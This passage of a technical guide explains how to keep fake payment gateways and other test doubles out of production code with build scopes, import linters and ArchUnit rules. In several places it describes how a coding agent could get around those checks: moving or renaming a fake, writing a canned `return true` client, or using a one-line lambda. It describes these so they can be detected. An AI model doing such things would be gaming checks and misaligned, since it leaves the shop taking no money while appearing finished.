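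Some programmers have reasons for treating test and production builds differently. In Go's *testing*, a discussion of a proposed function that tells a program whether it is running under test, one participant asked why anyone would want to write untestable code. Another had seen production safeguards get in the way of local testing and wanted to switch them off. Go later added the function. Switching off a retry timer in tests does little harm, but a payment client tested without its network call is missing the part most likely to be wrong.

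### Where to keep a shared fake

If the shop grows, the teams that handle refunds and subscriptions will also need a `FakePaymentGateway`. One copy that the payments team maintains is better than three that become inconsistent. The team can put it in a separate test-support package or ship it beside the real client.

In Go, other packages can't use definitions from a `_test.go` file, even in their tests. A shared fake therefore has to go into an ordinary package, which `go build` compiles like any other. Google's *best practices* for Go recommends giving that package a name ending in `test`, such as `creditcardtest` for a stub credit card service whose `Charge` method always returns no error. If the project uses Bazel, the package should also be marked test-only; otherwise, the name is the main safeguard.

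Gradle supports the separate package directly. A plugin adds a `testFixtures` source set, where "fixtures" means any helper code for tests, including fakes. Tests can use it and production code in the same project cannot. Another team asks for the real client and the fake separately:

```kotlin
dependencies {
    implementation(project(":payments"))
    testImplementation(testFixtures(project(":payments")))
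}
```

Android projects have had proper support for this since version 8.5.0 of their Gradle plugin. Before that, according to the blog post *Boosting test reusability with test fixtures*, developers made a separate module or kept their test helpers in the main source set. Gradle publishes the fixtures as a separate archive, so the production program does not contain the fake unless somebody adds the fixtures as a production dependency. But that again takes a one-word edit, from `testImplementation` to `implementation` on the second line.

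The reason to ship the fake beside the client is to test the exact program that customers will use. Bazel's documentation advises against marking a fake as test-only if integration tests need it inside the same binaries that go to production. For example, a test might start the finished program, select the fake with a setting and place an order. Without the fake in the program, the test needs a different build and misses any fault that exists only in the release build. The same documentation says that code should definitely be test-only if just including it is dangerous, for example because it always overrides normal behaviour.

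Developers also want to run a service on a laptop. The Go package *go testing interface* lets a running program call test helpers. According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, the only good reason to do this is to provide a "dev mode" with in-memory dependencies.

Shipping a fake does bring back the risk of the configured double, since one wrong environment variable could give customers free goods. In Go, a fake can guard against this by calling `AssertInTest`, a function from pkg.go.dev's *testenv* (2026) that crashes the program if it is not a test binary. But that would also stop the fake from working in dev mode and in tests of the release program, which were the reasons for shipping it. The guard fits better in a package like `creditcardtest`, where any use outside a test is a mistake.

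For a payment gateway, the separate package is the better choice. Developers can still run the shop on a laptop if the team gives them a second starting file on the test side:

```python
# tests/dev_main.py
from shop.checkout import Checkout
from tests.fakes import FakePaymentGateway
checkout = Checkout(FakePaymentGateway())
```

`main.py` then goes back to its single line with `HttpPaymentGateway()`, and there is no variable to forget. The drawback is that nobody runs `main.py` on a laptop any more, so the team has to test it against the payment company's test account. A shop that takes money needs that test anyway. Shipping a fake is easier to defend where a mistake would be obvious and do little harm, such as when a fake map service shows every customer the same street.

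### The payment routes

With the fake in a test-support package, the build affects the five routes as follows:

| Route | Java shop with Maven | Python shop |
|---|---|---|
| Imported double | does not compile | fails at start, if the server runs the wheel |
| Library mock | does not compile, while Mockito has `test` scope | runs, because `unittest.mock` is always there |
| Hand-written double | runs | runs |
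| Canned response | runs | runs |
| Configured double | does not compile | fails at start, if the server runs the wheel |

The last row applies only if `main.py` imports the fake at the top of the file. If the import is inside the `else` branch, a server with the right setting works normally and a server without it stops with an error, which is far better than giving goods away.

The build cannot stop hand-written doubles or canned responses. A coding agent working in Java that gets the error `package org.mockito does not exist` can leave the build file alone and write a five-line `SimplePaymentGateway` in `src/main/java`, which compiles on the first attempt.

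## Import rules that forbid production code from using test code

An import-boundary rule forbids files in one part of a project from importing files or libraries in another. It is checked against the source files without running or packaging them, so it can catch some of the test doubles that get through the build, including the two described earlier, `unittest.mock` in Python and a bundled Sinon in JavaScript. The check also runs in a coding agent's sandbox, where it can report an import that works there but will fail on the server.

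### The algorithm

The check has five steps:

1. Parse each source file into a syntax tree, the structured form of the code that a compiler also works from.
2. Extract every import from the tree, with its line number.
3. Resolve each import to a file in the repository or to an installed package. For example, `from tests.fakes import FakePaymentGateway` leads to `tests/fakes.py`.
4. Label each file as production or test according to its path, and label mocking libraries as test code.
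5. Report every import that leads from a production file to test code.

Imports in the opposite direction are fine, because a test has to import the code it tests. For the Python shop, a short script is enough:

```python
# check_imports.py
import ast, sys
from pathlib import Path

BANNED = ("tests.", "unittest.mock.")

def imported_names(path):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
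        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            for item in node.names:
                yield node.lineno, item.name
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom) and node.level == 0:
            for item in node.names:
                yield node.lineno, f"{node.module}.{item.name}"

found = False
for path in sorted(Path("shop").rglob("*.py")):
    for line, name in imported_names(path):
        if f"{name}.".startswith(BANNED):
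            print(f"{path}:{line} imports {name}")
            found = True
sys.exit(found)
```

Resolving the imports and labelling the modules takes almost no code, because Python module names follow the folders. Everything under `shop` is production code, and everything whose name begins with `tests` is test code. The script skips relative imports such as `from . import gateway` because they cannot leave the `shop` package. When run on the version of the shop that imports the double, it prints `shop/main.py:2 imports tests.fakes.FakePaymentGateway` and exits with an error, which stops the automated checks on that change.

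`ast.walk` also visits the inside of functions and `if` branches, so the script finds an import in a rarely used branch at once.

### Rules in existing tools

dependency-cruiser checks imports in JavaScript and TypeScript projects. The command `npx depcruise --init` writes a starting set of rules, and `npx depcruise src` applies them. The sample rule in dependency-cruiser's *Dependency cruiser*, the tool's introductory page, is the one that a TypeScript version of the shop would need:

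```js
{
  name: 'not-to-test',
  severity: 'error',
  from: { pathNot: '^test' },
  to: { path: '^test' }
}
```

The two patterns are regular expressions that match the paths of the importing file and the imported file. `^test` matches any path that begins with "test", so no file outside the test folder may import a file inside it. In version 12 and earlier, the command finds the rules only if it is run with the option `--config`.

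Another rule covers libraries. *dependency-cruiser.js*, a configuration that the tool generated for one project in 2023, includes it in a slightly longer form:

```js
{
  name: 'not-to-dev-dep',
  severity: 'error',
  from: { path: '^(app)', pathNot: '\\.(spec|test)\\.(js|ts)$' },
  to: { dependencyTypes: ['npm-dev'] }
}
```

`npm-dev` matches any package listed under `devDependencies` in `package.json`, so the rule reports an error if `app/checkout.js` imports Sinon. The error message advises declaring the package under `dependencies` instead. That is the right fix for a currency library listed in the wrong group, but doing the same with Sinon removes the error and leaves Sinon in the shipped program. Banning the library by name, with `to: { path: 'node_modules/sinon' }`, works whichever group lists it.

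The lint rules of import-integrity, also for JavaScript, go a step further. import-integrity's *no-test-imports-in-prod* describes a rule that recognises test files by patterns in their names and folders, such as `.test.` and `__test__`, and reports any production file that imports one. The rule also covers helpers that have to sit in a production file although only tests should use them. The team gives these names beginning with `_testOnly`:

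```ts
// src/payments/fake.ts
export class _testOnlyFakeGateway implements PaymentGateway {
  charge(card: string, amount: number) { return true; }
}
```

If `main.ts` imports `_testOnlyFakeGateway`, the rule reports it. This is the only rule in this section that can identify a double by its name instead of its location, and it works only if the author of the double uses the prefix.

archlint, another JavaScript tool, has a detector called `test_leakage`, which archlinter's *Test Leakage* describes. It reports production code that imports test files or mock files, with high severity by default.

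In Python, Ruff, a linter from the company Astral, can ban a module by name. The rule in Astral's *banned-api (TID251)* reports a module that a file imports, or a member that it accesses, if the project has put that name on a list. To allow `unittest.mock` only in tests, the shop would add this to `pyproject.toml`:

```toml
[tool.ruff.lint]
extend-select = ["TID251"]

[tool.ruff.lint.flake8-tidy-imports.banned-api]
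"unittest.mock".msg = "Use mocks only under tests/."

[tool.ruff.lint.per-file-ignores]
"tests/**" = ["TID251"]
```

Sourcery's *Dont-Import-Test-Modules* describes a Python rule meant to keep tests from depending on each other, although its name suggests that it protects production code. It recommends moving shared helpers out of test modules into a helper module, which is where a fake would be.

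A rule's severity affects whether developers fix the violations it reports. With `error`, the dependency-cruiser command fails, so a team can block the change. With `warn`, the command prints the violation and succeeds. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026), a study of the import rules in agents' instruction files, cites an industrial case in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations after four months. The architects often changed the model of the architecture instead of the code. Production code rarely imports test code in a healthy project, so a team can treat such imports as errors from the start.

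### Following chains of imports

The transitive check starts at an entry point, such as `shop/main.py`, and follows imports from file to file, visiting each file once, until it has covered every file the program could load through ordinary imports. If one of them is test code, the tool reports the chain of imports that led there.

If every file in a project is either production or test code, and a check of direct imports covers all production files, then a transitive check, which follows chains of imports, finds no additional violations. Any chain from production code to test code must include a production file that imports a test file directly, and the direct check reports that import. The transitive check helps when some files have neither label. Teams often have a folder of scripts or developer tools that production code shouldn't use but that may itself use fakes.

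Suppose a coding agent, unable to reach the payment company, finds such a folder and uses a helper from it. Apart from `checkout.py`, which plays no part in the fault, three files matter:

```python
# shop/main.py
from devtools.local import make_gateway
from shop.checkout import Checkout
checkout = Checkout(make_gateway())

# devtools/local.py
from tests.fakes import FakePaymentGateway

def make_gateway():
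    return FakePaymentGateway()

# tests/fakes.py
class FakePaymentGateway:
    def charge(self, card, amount):
        return True
```

The script `check_imports.py` passes this code. `main.py` imports from `devtools`, which is not on the banned list, and the script never opens `devtools/local.py` because that file is outside `shop`.

Import Linter, a Python tool whose rules are called contracts, can follow the chain. According to Import Linter's *Contract types*, a contract of the type `forbidden` covers all the modules inside the named packages and also checks indirect imports. The full rule for the shop goes in a file called `.importlinter`:

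```ini
[importlinter]
root_packages =
    shop
    devtools
include_external_packages = True

[importlinter:contract:no-test-code]
name = Production code must not use test code
type = forbidden
source_modules =
    shop
forbidden_modules =
    tests
    unittest
```

The contract forbids all of `unittest` because Import Linter accepts external packages only by their top-level name. A production module has no more reason to import `unittest` than `unittest.mock`, so the wider ban has little downside.

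Run by hand, the check goes as follows. Import Linter reads the files in `shop` and `devtools` and finds two arrows that matter, `shop.main` → `devtools.local` and `devtools.local` → `tests`. The whole `tests` folder is a single point in the graph, because it is not among the root packages. Grimp, a library that builds import graphs for Python, calls such a point a squashed module. The walk starts at `shop.main` and reaches `devtools.local`, which no contract forbids. From there it reaches `tests`, which is on the forbidden list, and the contract fails with a report of roughly this form:

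```
shop is not allowed to import tests:
  shop.main -> devtools.local (l.1)
  devtools.local -> tests (l.1)
```

The report names the line in `main.py` that needs to change.

The contract would pass if `root_packages` listed only `shop`, because `devtools` would then be an external package, and Import Linter does not analyse the imports of external packages. For the same reason, an installed library that uses `unittest` internally does not cause a false alarm. Setting `allow_indirect_imports` to `True` would also make the contract pass here, since it limits the check to direct imports.

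Rules that follow import chains can also raise false alarms. In Go, the import graph connects packages, and a package's `_test.go` files sit in the same folder as its production files. If `checkout_test.go` imports a package called `fakes`, the graph contains an arrow from `checkout` to `fakes`, although the shipped program never loads the fakes. A rule that follows chains from `main` then reports a violation. godep-cruiser's *godep cruiser* describes an option, off by default, that leaves out arrows formed only by files with certain paths, such as test files. An arrow that a production file also forms stays in the graph.

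JavaScript programs can also load a module on demand with `import()`. A dependency-cruiser user wanted to allow a large library to be loaded this way but forbid ordinary import chains to it, and reported that the tool could not combine the two conditions. A payment shop doesn't need that exception, because a fake payment client approves every charge even when it is loaded on demand.

### Where the graph is wrong or incomplete

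Some production code chooses its modules by name while it runs. Frameworks often do this on purpose, so that a setting can select a component:

```python
# shop/main.py
module = importlib.import_module(os.environ["GATEWAY_MODULE"])
checkout = Checkout(module.Gateway())
```

The import graph shows this code importing only `importlib` and `os`. If the variable contains `tests.fakes`, the program loads the fake, and no import rule can report it, because the name isn't in the source code. Ghimire and Damian's checker counts only static imports and, as they note, misses dependencies loaded at runtime. If the name appears in the code, as in `import_module("tests.fakes")`, a text search for `"tests.` in production modules finds it. JavaScript has a milder version of the problem in functions that wrap `require`. The team can list these functions under `exoticRequireStrings` in the dependency-cruiser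 configuration, and the tool then treats calls to them as imports.

TypeScript projects often define short names for long paths, known as path aliases. The file `tsconfig.json` might map `@fakes/*` to `test/fakes/*`, so that a file can contain this line:

```ts
import { FakePaymentGateway } from '@fakes/payment';
```

A checker that does not read `tsconfig.json` treats the alias `@fakes` as a package name, finds no such package and records no dependency on the test folder, so the rule passes. dependency-cruiser can read aliases from `tsconfig.json` or from the configuration of the bundler webpack. The 2023 configuration also contains a rule called `not-to-unresolvable`, which reports every import that the tool cannot trace to a file. A project should enable this rule together with `not-to-test`, which can miss imports of test code that the tool fails to resolve.

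Checkers still make errors when they resolve imports carefully. Ghimire and Damian's checker handles relative paths, aliases and package names in eleven families of languages. They reviewed the 51 rules that it reported as already broken when they were written, and 2 of those reports came from an import that the checker had traced to the wrong place. They also reviewed 40 rules that the checker had passed, and 5 of them had a violation it had missed. The rules covered many kinds of boundaries, such as keeping a user interface from using a database, so these figures are only a rough guide for test code.

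A rule can mistake test files for production files, or the reverse, even when it traces imports correctly. The pattern `^test` matches only paths that begin with "test", so in a repository with several packages it misses `packages/payments/test/fakes.ts`. It also matches `testimonials/`, so it would stop a shop's home page from importing any customer reviews kept there. Fakes also end up in folders such as `testing`, `support`, `examples` or `__mocks__`, and a pattern written for one project rarely covers the folder names used in another. import-integrity lets a team add its own patterns for test files.

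As with the folders that go into the wheel, it is safer to list what production code may import. In Python, that means the `shop` package, the libraries that the shop declares as dependencies, and the standard library without `unittest`:

```python
ALLOWED = {"shop", "requests"} | (sys.stdlib_module_names - {"unittest"})
```

If `check_imports.py` reported every import whose top-level name is not in this set, it would find `devtools` even if nobody had thought to forbid it. The team would then have to add each new library to the set, a one-word edit that a reviewer can judge quickly. Whichever form the rule takes, the team should add a forbidden import once to confirm that the check fails. Otherwise, a misspelled pattern goes unnoticed as long as nobody breaks the rule.

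False alarms come mostly from imports that exist only for type checking. A TypeScript file might need the type of a record that the fake stores:

```ts
import type { RecordedCharge } from '../test/fakes';
```

The TypeScript compiler removes this line, so the shipped program does not contain the fake. By default, dependency-cruiser ignores dependencies that disappear in compilation, but the 2023 configuration sets `tsPreCompilationDeps: true`, so `not-to-test` would report the line. Python programmers put such imports under `if TYPE_CHECKING:`, a condition that is false when the program runs, and Import Linter can ignore them with its `exclude_type_checking_imports` option. Ignoring them is safe for this purpose because Python never performs the import, so if an agent's code tried to use the fake at run time, the program would stop with a `NameError`.

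### What ten checkers missed

The best evidence on how completely such tools detect dependencies comes from Java. In *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking*, Pruijt, Köppe and colleagues (2016) tested ten tools that compare code with rules about which module may use which. On average, the tools detected 77% of the dependencies in code written for the study and 72% of those in one module of FreeMind, an open-source mind-mapping program. The tools differed widely, and all had room for improvement.

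The test manual, *Accuracy Test of Software Architecture Compliance Checking Tools* (2015), explains the set-up. The test code contains 34 types of dependency, 25 of them direct and 9 indirect. In 64 classes, the code breaks a rule. Another 64 cases are copies of these classes in packages that no rule restricts, so any report about a copy is a false alarm. The direct types fall into six categories, which would look like this in a Java shop that uses a fake:

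| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Call | `gateway.charge(card, 4200)` |
| Access | `FakeGateway.TEST_CARD` |
| Inheritance | `class LiveGateway extends FakeGateway` |
| Declaration | `FakeGateway gateway;` |
| Annotation | `@FakeSettings class Main` |
| Import | `import shop.testing.FakeGateway;` |

Pruijt and colleagues identified ten types of dependency that were hard for the tools to detect, and checked how often they occur in five open-source systems. A tool that reads only import lines can miss some dependencies. In one test case, a class inherits an object from its parent class and reads one of the object's variables, so it depends on the object's type without importing it. A tool that reads compiled files may miss a dependency on a constant, because the Java compiler copies the constant's value into the class that uses it.

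A rule would probably catch more than 77% of the leftover doubles that production code imports. The researchers designed each case to contain, as far as possible, only the type of dependency under test, whereas ordinary code uses a class in several ways at once. A `Main` class with a fake gateway would usually import the fake, call its constructor and declare a variable of its type, and a tool needs to detect only one of these to report the violation. The 77% figure comes from tools that are about ten years old, and the test covers only Java.

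Import rules can miss a common case in Java, where classes in the same package can use each other without importing anything. Java programmers usually put a test in the same package as the class it tests. For example, `src/test/java/shop/payments/FakeGateway.java` and `src/main/java/shop/payments/Main.java` both belong to `shop.payments`, so `Main` can create a `FakeGateway` without an import line, and a rule about package names can't tell the two apart. The separation in the Maven build does catch this case, because the fake isn't available when Maven compiles `Main`. In Java, the import rule is therefore mainly a second safeguard in case an edit to the build file removes that separation. The rule matters more in Python and JavaScript, where the build gives weaker protection.

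### A double that imports nothing forbidden

The shop with the hand-written double passes every rule so far. Its imports are these:

| Importing file | Imports | Label of the target |
|---|---|---|
| `shop/main.py` | `shop.checkout` | production |
| `shop/main.py` | `shop.payments.simple_gateway` | production |
| `shop/payments/simple_gateway.py` | `shop.payments.gateway` | production |

Import rules do not flag `SimplePaymentGateway` because it imports no test code. It needs only a list and the value `True`, which are built into Python. A stricter list of allowed imports would not catch it either, because the file imports less than a real client would. The canned response in `HttpPaymentGateway` also passes because it needs no import from test code.

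A rule against test imports can even lead an agent towards this route. If the check reports that `main.py` imports `tests.fakes`, one way to satisfy it is to move the fake:

```
git mv tests/fakes.py shop/payments/local_gateway.py
```

If a developer moves a fake payment client out of the test folder and updates the import, the check passes but the shop still takes no money. Some tools come close to recommending this move. archlint advises moving shared logic to a production-safe location, and dependency-cruiser's `not-to-spec` message suggests moving useful code out of a test file into a helper or a mock. That is good advice for a function that formats dates, but import-integrity's documentation suits a fake better because it says the helper probably does not belong in production code at all. A team that writes its own error message could name the right fix, for example "Use HttpPaymentGateway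 here; if you have no API key, stop and ask."

The team keeps the configured double among the production modules on purpose, so the rule needs an exception list. Import Linter's `protected` contract type forbids direct imports of a module except by the modules on a list. The shop could protect `shop.payments.fake` and allow only the developers' starting file to import it. `main.py` could then no longer choose the fake, whatever the server's settings contain.

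A check for unused code can sometimes reveal a hand-written double indirectly, because production code stops using the real client when the double replaces it. import-integrity's *no-test-only-imports* describes a rule that reports an export from a production file if only tests import it. Suppose the TypeScript shop already has a working `HttpPaymentGateway` with its own test, and an agent that cannot reach the payment company changes `main.ts` to use a new `SimplePaymentGateway`. Only the test now imports the real client, so the rule reports it. One of the rule's two documented purposes is to catch a similar case, in which a refactoring removes the last production use of some code but a test still imports it. An agent could silence the report by renaming the class `_testOnlyHttpPaymentGateway`, but a reviewer would probably notice that name in a payment client.

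If the shop has no real client when the agent starts, as when the task is to connect the checkout for the first time, no code becomes unused. `SimplePaymentGateway` is then the only implementation of the interface, so the rule reports nothing.

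## ArchUnit rules on types, names and required dependencies

A hand-written payment double passes an import rule because it imports nothing forbidden. It can still be detected by its type (it implements `PaymentGateway`), its name and package, and its lack of any dependency that could reach the payment company. A team can write rules about all of these with ArchUnit, a free library for checking the structure of Java code. These rules, called architecture tests, run as ordinary tests, so a coding agent that runs the shop's test suite in its sandbox also runs them.

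### How ArchUnit reads a program

ArchUnit works on bytecode, the compiled form of Java code, which the compiler writes into one class file per class. A check has four steps:

1. The importer reads the class files.
2. For each one it creates an object that holds the class's name, package, interfaces, annotations, fields and methods.
3. It records every method call, constructor call and field access, with its line number, and links the classes in both directions, so a rule can ask what `Main` uses and also what uses `Checkout`.
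4. Each rule selects some of the classes and tests a condition on them. If any class breaks the condition, the test fails and lists the violations.

Most rules therefore have the form "classes that … should …". In Java, the shop consists of these classes:

```
shop.Main                               the wiring
shop.Checkout
shop.payments.PaymentGateway            the service interface
shop.payments.http.HttpPaymentGateway   the real client
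```

`shop.payments.http` is the adapter package, the place for classes that connect the shop to the payment company. The real client sends its requests with `HttpClient`, the network client in Java's standard library. The rules go into one test class:

```java
// src/test/java/shop/ArchitectureTest.java
@AnalyzeClasses(packages = "shop", importOptions = DoNotIncludeTests.class)
class ArchitectureTest {
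    // the rules go here, each marked @ArchTest
}
```

The import option `DoNotIncludeTests` leaves out compiled tests. Without it, a ban on Mockito would report every test that uses Mockito. The option recognises the test folders of typical Maven and Gradle builds. For other layouts, ArchUnit's guide shows how to write an option that skips any location containing `/test/`. That option would also skip a production package called `shop.test`, because its compiled classes lie in `target/classes/shop/test/`, so the rules would miss any test double there.

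The compiler writes a used class's full name into the class file even when both classes are in the same package, so ArchUnit finds same-package uses that import rules miss.

### No test libraries

The weakest of the four rules for the shop repeats the import rule in Java:

```java
@ArchTest
static final ArchRule no_test_libraries = noClasses()
    .should().dependOnClassesThat()
    .resideInAnyPackage("org.mockito..", "org.junit..", "testsupport..");
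```

The two dots stand for any number of subpackages, and `testsupport` is the package of the team's shared fakes. If `Main` creates its gateway with Mockito, the failure looks roughly like this:

```
Rule 'no classes should depend on classes that reside in any package
['org.mockito..', 'org.junit..', 'testsupport..']' was violated (1 times):
Method <shop.Main.main([Ljava.lang.String;)> calls method
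<org.mockito.Mockito.mock(java.lang.Class)> in (Main.java:8)
```

When the test libraries have test scope in Maven, this message never appears because `Main` doesn't compile. If somebody deletes the line `<scope>test</scope>` from the build file, the rule still catches library mocks and imported doubles, so an agent would have to get past a second check to ship either of them. The rule doesn't catch the other three routes, because none of them needs a test library. False alarms are rare, but a company that ships a test kit to its partners has production classes that need JUnit and would have to exempt that package.

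.NET programmers can get the same rule from an analyser, an add-on that runs inside the compiler. Cratis' *CRARCH0014 No test types in production* describes a rule that reports an error whenever a production assembly, the compiled unit in .NET, refers to testing or specification types. The error appears during compilation, whereas ArchUnit reports violations only when the tests run. The recommended fix is to remove the reference, which leaves the same loophole as any import rule.

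### No doubles by name

A name rule looks at the classes themselves:

```java
@ArchTest
static final ArchRule no_doubles_by_name = noClasses()
    .should().haveNameMatching(".*(Fake|Mock|Stub|InMemory).*");
```

A naming rule finds the configured double if the team called it `FakePaymentGateway`. It also finds a fake that someone moved from the test folder into production code without renaming it, even though that move satisfies the import rule. It misses library mocks, because Mockito creates their classes at runtime and there is no class file to check. It also misses a fake named `SimplePaymentGateway` and any canned response inside `HttpPaymentGateway`.

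The rule flags a good deal of legitimate code. An `InMemoryPriceCache` keeps real prices in memory to save time, and a payroll program in the United States may well have a class called `PayStub`. An offline mode that lets developers or a shop assistant try the program without a connection breaks the rule by design.

The name rule may do the most harm when an agent obeys it, because the quickest way to satisfy it is to rename `FakePaymentGateway` to `LocalPaymentGateway`. The shop then still takes no money, and the reviewer has lost the only plain clue. The rule is therefore better as a warning that prompts a person to look at the class than as an error that the agent must remove.

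An annotation can identify test code in place of a name. Java programmers mark a method or class `@VisibleForTesting` when they have made it accessible only for tests. CodeQL, a code scanner, has a query called *Use of VisibleForTesting in production code* that warns when production code uses such a member. Apache Flink, an open-source system for processing streams of data, enforces a similar ArchUnit rule for methods. If the shop's team annotates its fake gateway, production code can't use it unnoticed. But an agent that writes its own double has no reason to add the annotation.

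### One package for payment clients

An agent can give its double any name, but the double must implement `PaymentGateway`, or `Checkout` won't accept it. A location rule uses that fact:

```java
@ArchTest
static final ArchRule clients_in_one_package = classes()
    .that().implement(PaymentGateway.class)
    .should().resideInAPackage("shop.payments.http..")
    .because("payment clients must call the payment company; "
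           + "if you cannot reach it, stop and ask");
```

If an agent writes `SimplePaymentGateway` in `shop.payments`, the rule reports it. It also reports an anonymous class inside `Main`, because the compiler writes a class file for that too.

Java has a shorter form that leaves no such file. When an interface has only one method, a programmer can supply an implementation as a lambda, a function without a name:

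```java
Checkout checkout = new Checkout((card, amount) -> true);
```

The one-line lambda is a complete payment double. Java creates its class only at run time, so no rule about classes that implement `PaymentGateway` can find it. The team can make the compiler reject the lambda by adding a second method to the interface, such as `refund`.

The rule also accepts any double inside the adapter package. A careful agent would put a new payment class there, and an agent that reads the failure message will move its class there. ArchUnit adds the text after `because` to that message, so the team can use it to describe the right fix. The canned response also passes, since `HttpPaymentGateway` is in the adapter package.

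A fake for an offline mode breaks the rule unless it sits beside the real client, which is a bad place for it. So does a `RetryingPaymentGateway`, a class that wraps the real client and repeats a charge after a failure. The wrapper can simply move into the adapter package. For the fake, the team can exempt one class by its full name and add a rule about who may use it:

```java
@ArchTest
static final ArchRule offline_only_in_dev = classes()
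    .that().haveFullyQualifiedName("shop.offline.OfflineGateway")
    .should().onlyHaveDependentClassesThat()
    .haveFullyQualifiedName("shop.DevMain");
```

Developers have their own starting class, `DevMain`. Like Import Linter's `protected` contract in the Python shop, the rule fails if `Main` also refers to the offline gateway. It is the only rule here that separates legitimate use of a configured double from dangerous use.

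### Every payment client must use the network

The rules so far forbid something. A required-dependency rule states what a class must use, and for a payment client that is a way to reach the payment company:

```java
@ArchTest
static final ArchRule clients_use_the_network = classes()
    .that().implement(PaymentGateway.class)
    .should().dependOnClassesThat()
    .haveFullyQualifiedName("java.net.http.HttpClient");
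```

A class passes if it has at least one matching dependency. `SimplePaymentGateway` has none, so it fails whatever its package or name. `HttpPaymentGateway` also fails if its `charge` method only returns `true`, so this is the first check in the report that detects a canned response.

In the Python shop, a leftover `import requests` was enough to make a canned client look connected. A leftover import does not help in Java, because the compiler drops it. A leftover field does:

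```java
public class HttpPaymentGateway implements PaymentGateway {
    private final HttpClient client = HttpClient.newHttpClient();

    public boolean charge(String card, long amount) {
        return true;  // TODO: call the payment API
    }
}
```

The class creates an `HttpClient`, so the rule passes. A stricter version needs a custom condition, which the team writes as a small class of its own. This one requires that `charge` itself sends something:

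```java
static final ArchCondition<JavaClass> sendFromCharge =
    new ArchCondition<JavaClass>("call HttpClient.send in charge") {
        @Override
        public void check(JavaClass gateway, ConditionEvents events) {
            boolean sends = gateway.getMethodCallsFromSelf().stream()
                .anyMatch(call -> call.getOrigin().getName().equals("charge")
                    && call.getTargetOwner().isEquivalentTo(HttpClient.class)
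                    && call.getName().equals("send"));
            if (!sends) {
                events.add(SimpleConditionEvent.violated(gateway,
                    gateway.getName() + " sends nothing in charge"));
            }
        }
    };
```

The stricter condition catches the leftover field but raises more false alarms. For example, it reports a correct client if `charge` makes the network call through a private method `post`. The looser rule can also report correct clients. If all the shop's clients share a helper class that owns the `HttpClient`, none of them depends on `HttpClient` directly, and the team should require a dependency on the helper instead. `RetryingPaymentGateway` also fails because it relies on the client it wraps for network calls, so it needs an exemption by name.

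Neither version catches an error handler that returns `true`, because the real call is there and ArchUnit's model contains calls and field accesses but not return values. For the same reason, a method that sends the request, ignores the reply and approves the charge passes the strictest rule above.

The table assumes that the build no longer stops anything, for example because an agent has changed the scope of the test libraries. The hand-written double is in `shop.payments` under its neutral name.

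| Route | Test libraries | Names | Location | Network client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported double | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| Library mock | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| Hand-written double | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Canned response, always | missed | missed | missed | caught, unless a leftover field remains |
| Canned response, in the error handler | missed | missed | missed | missed |
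| Configured double | missed | caught, if the name says so | caught | caught |

The first row has misses under "Names" because `testsupport` is outside the package `shop`, so ArchUnit doesn't include the fake in the classes it checks. If the team had named the package `shop.testsupport`, the importer would have found the fake on the classpath, and three rules would have reported it even if only tests used it.

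### Required rules in dependency-cruiser

JavaScript projects can write required-dependency rules with dependency-cruiser, the import checker that also supplied the rule `not-to-test`. A TypeScript shop would add this:

```js
required: [{
  name: 'payment-clients-use-http',
  severity: 'error',
  module: { path: '^src/payments/http/' },
  to: { path: '^src/lib/http\\.ts$' }
}]
```

Every file in the adapter folder must import `src/lib/http.ts`, the shop's own wrapper for network calls. The wrapper is necessary because JavaScript's built-in `fetch` function needs no import, so checking imports would not distinguish a real client that calls `fetch` directly from a fake.

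dependency-cruiser compares files and paths, while ArchUnit also has the types. The rule can therefore select a folder but not "everything that implements `PaymentGateway`", and a double in another folder passes. A newer feature makes up for some of this. According to NewReleases' *npm dependency-cruiser 16.8.0-beta-1*, required rules can now follow chains of imports through an attribute called `reachable`:

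```js
{
  name: 'shop-reaches-real-client',
  severity: 'error',
  module: { path: '^src/main\\.ts$' },
  to: { path: '^src/payments/http/gateway\\.ts$', reachable: true }
}
```

This rule starts from the wiring instead of the client. If an agent replaces the real client in `main.ts` with a double, whatever its folder or name, the import chain breaks and the rule fails, unless another file reachable from `main.ts` still imports the client. The rule would also catch the one-line lambda, which ArchUnit's location and network rules miss. It can't catch a configured double, because `main.ts` then imports both gateways.

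### What the class files hide

Like other tools that read class files, ArchUnit misses constants that the compiler has copied from another class. Suppose the shared fakes include a class of fixed replies, and an agent uses one in the real client:

```java
public boolean charge(String card, long amount) {
    return TestReplies.APPROVED;  // static final boolean APPROVED = true
}
```

The class file contains the same instructions as for `return true`. A user named Giorgio reported this to ArchUnit's developers after his rule forbidding one package to depend on another reported no violation when he used a constant across the boundary. ArchUnitNET's *Constant Fields* documents the same limit for the .NET version, where the compiler leaves only an instruction to load a string.

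The gap also affects Maven's dependency analysis. According to an Apache issue report, it can recommend `test` scope for a library that production code needs only for a constant, and following the advice breaks the build.

According to a message on an OpenJDK mailing list, the Java compiler still lists the class that owns the constant in the constant pool, a table at the start of each class file, and recent versions of Gradle read it there. A better checker could do the same. The gap matters little for the shop because the network rule catches this client anyway.

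Loading by name is the more serious gap. A program can find a class at run time from a piece of text:

```java
String name = System.getenv("GATEWAY_CLASS");
PaymentGateway gateway = (PaymentGateway)
    Class.forName(name).getDeclaredConstructor().newInstance();
```

Java programmers call this technique reflection. ArchUnit records the call to `Class.forName` but no dependency on the gateway. Native Image, an Oracle program that compiles Java into a stand-alone executable, has a similar problem because it must determine in advance which classes the compiled program will load. Oracle's *Reflection Use in Native Images* explains that it tries to identify them by static analysis, and that developers have to supply metadata for the rest.

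Reflection hides the arrow but not the class. If `GATEWAY_CLASS` names `shop.payments.SimplePaymentGateway`, the location and network rules still report that class, since they check every class in the program whether or not anything uses it. A fake outside the analysis, such as one from `testsupport`, does slip through, and so does an offline gateway that only `DevMain` may use. The team can forbid the call itself:

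```java
noClasses().should().callMethod(Class.class, "forName", String.class)
```

This covers the shop's own classes only. Many Java frameworks create objects by reflection in their own code, which the rule doesn't examine.

### Rules that check nothing

A rule can pass because it has no classes to check, for example after somebody renames the package it covers. To prevent this, ArchUnit by default fails any rule whose "that" part selects no classes. A team can turn this check off for one rule with `allowEmptyShould(true)` or for all rules with the setting `archRule.failOnEmptyShould=false`.

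The default helps the shop if the real client does not exist yet and an agent connects the checkout with the one-line lambda. No class then implements `PaymentGateway`, so the location and network rules have nothing to check, and both fail. They pass if the real client exists but `Main` no longer uses it.

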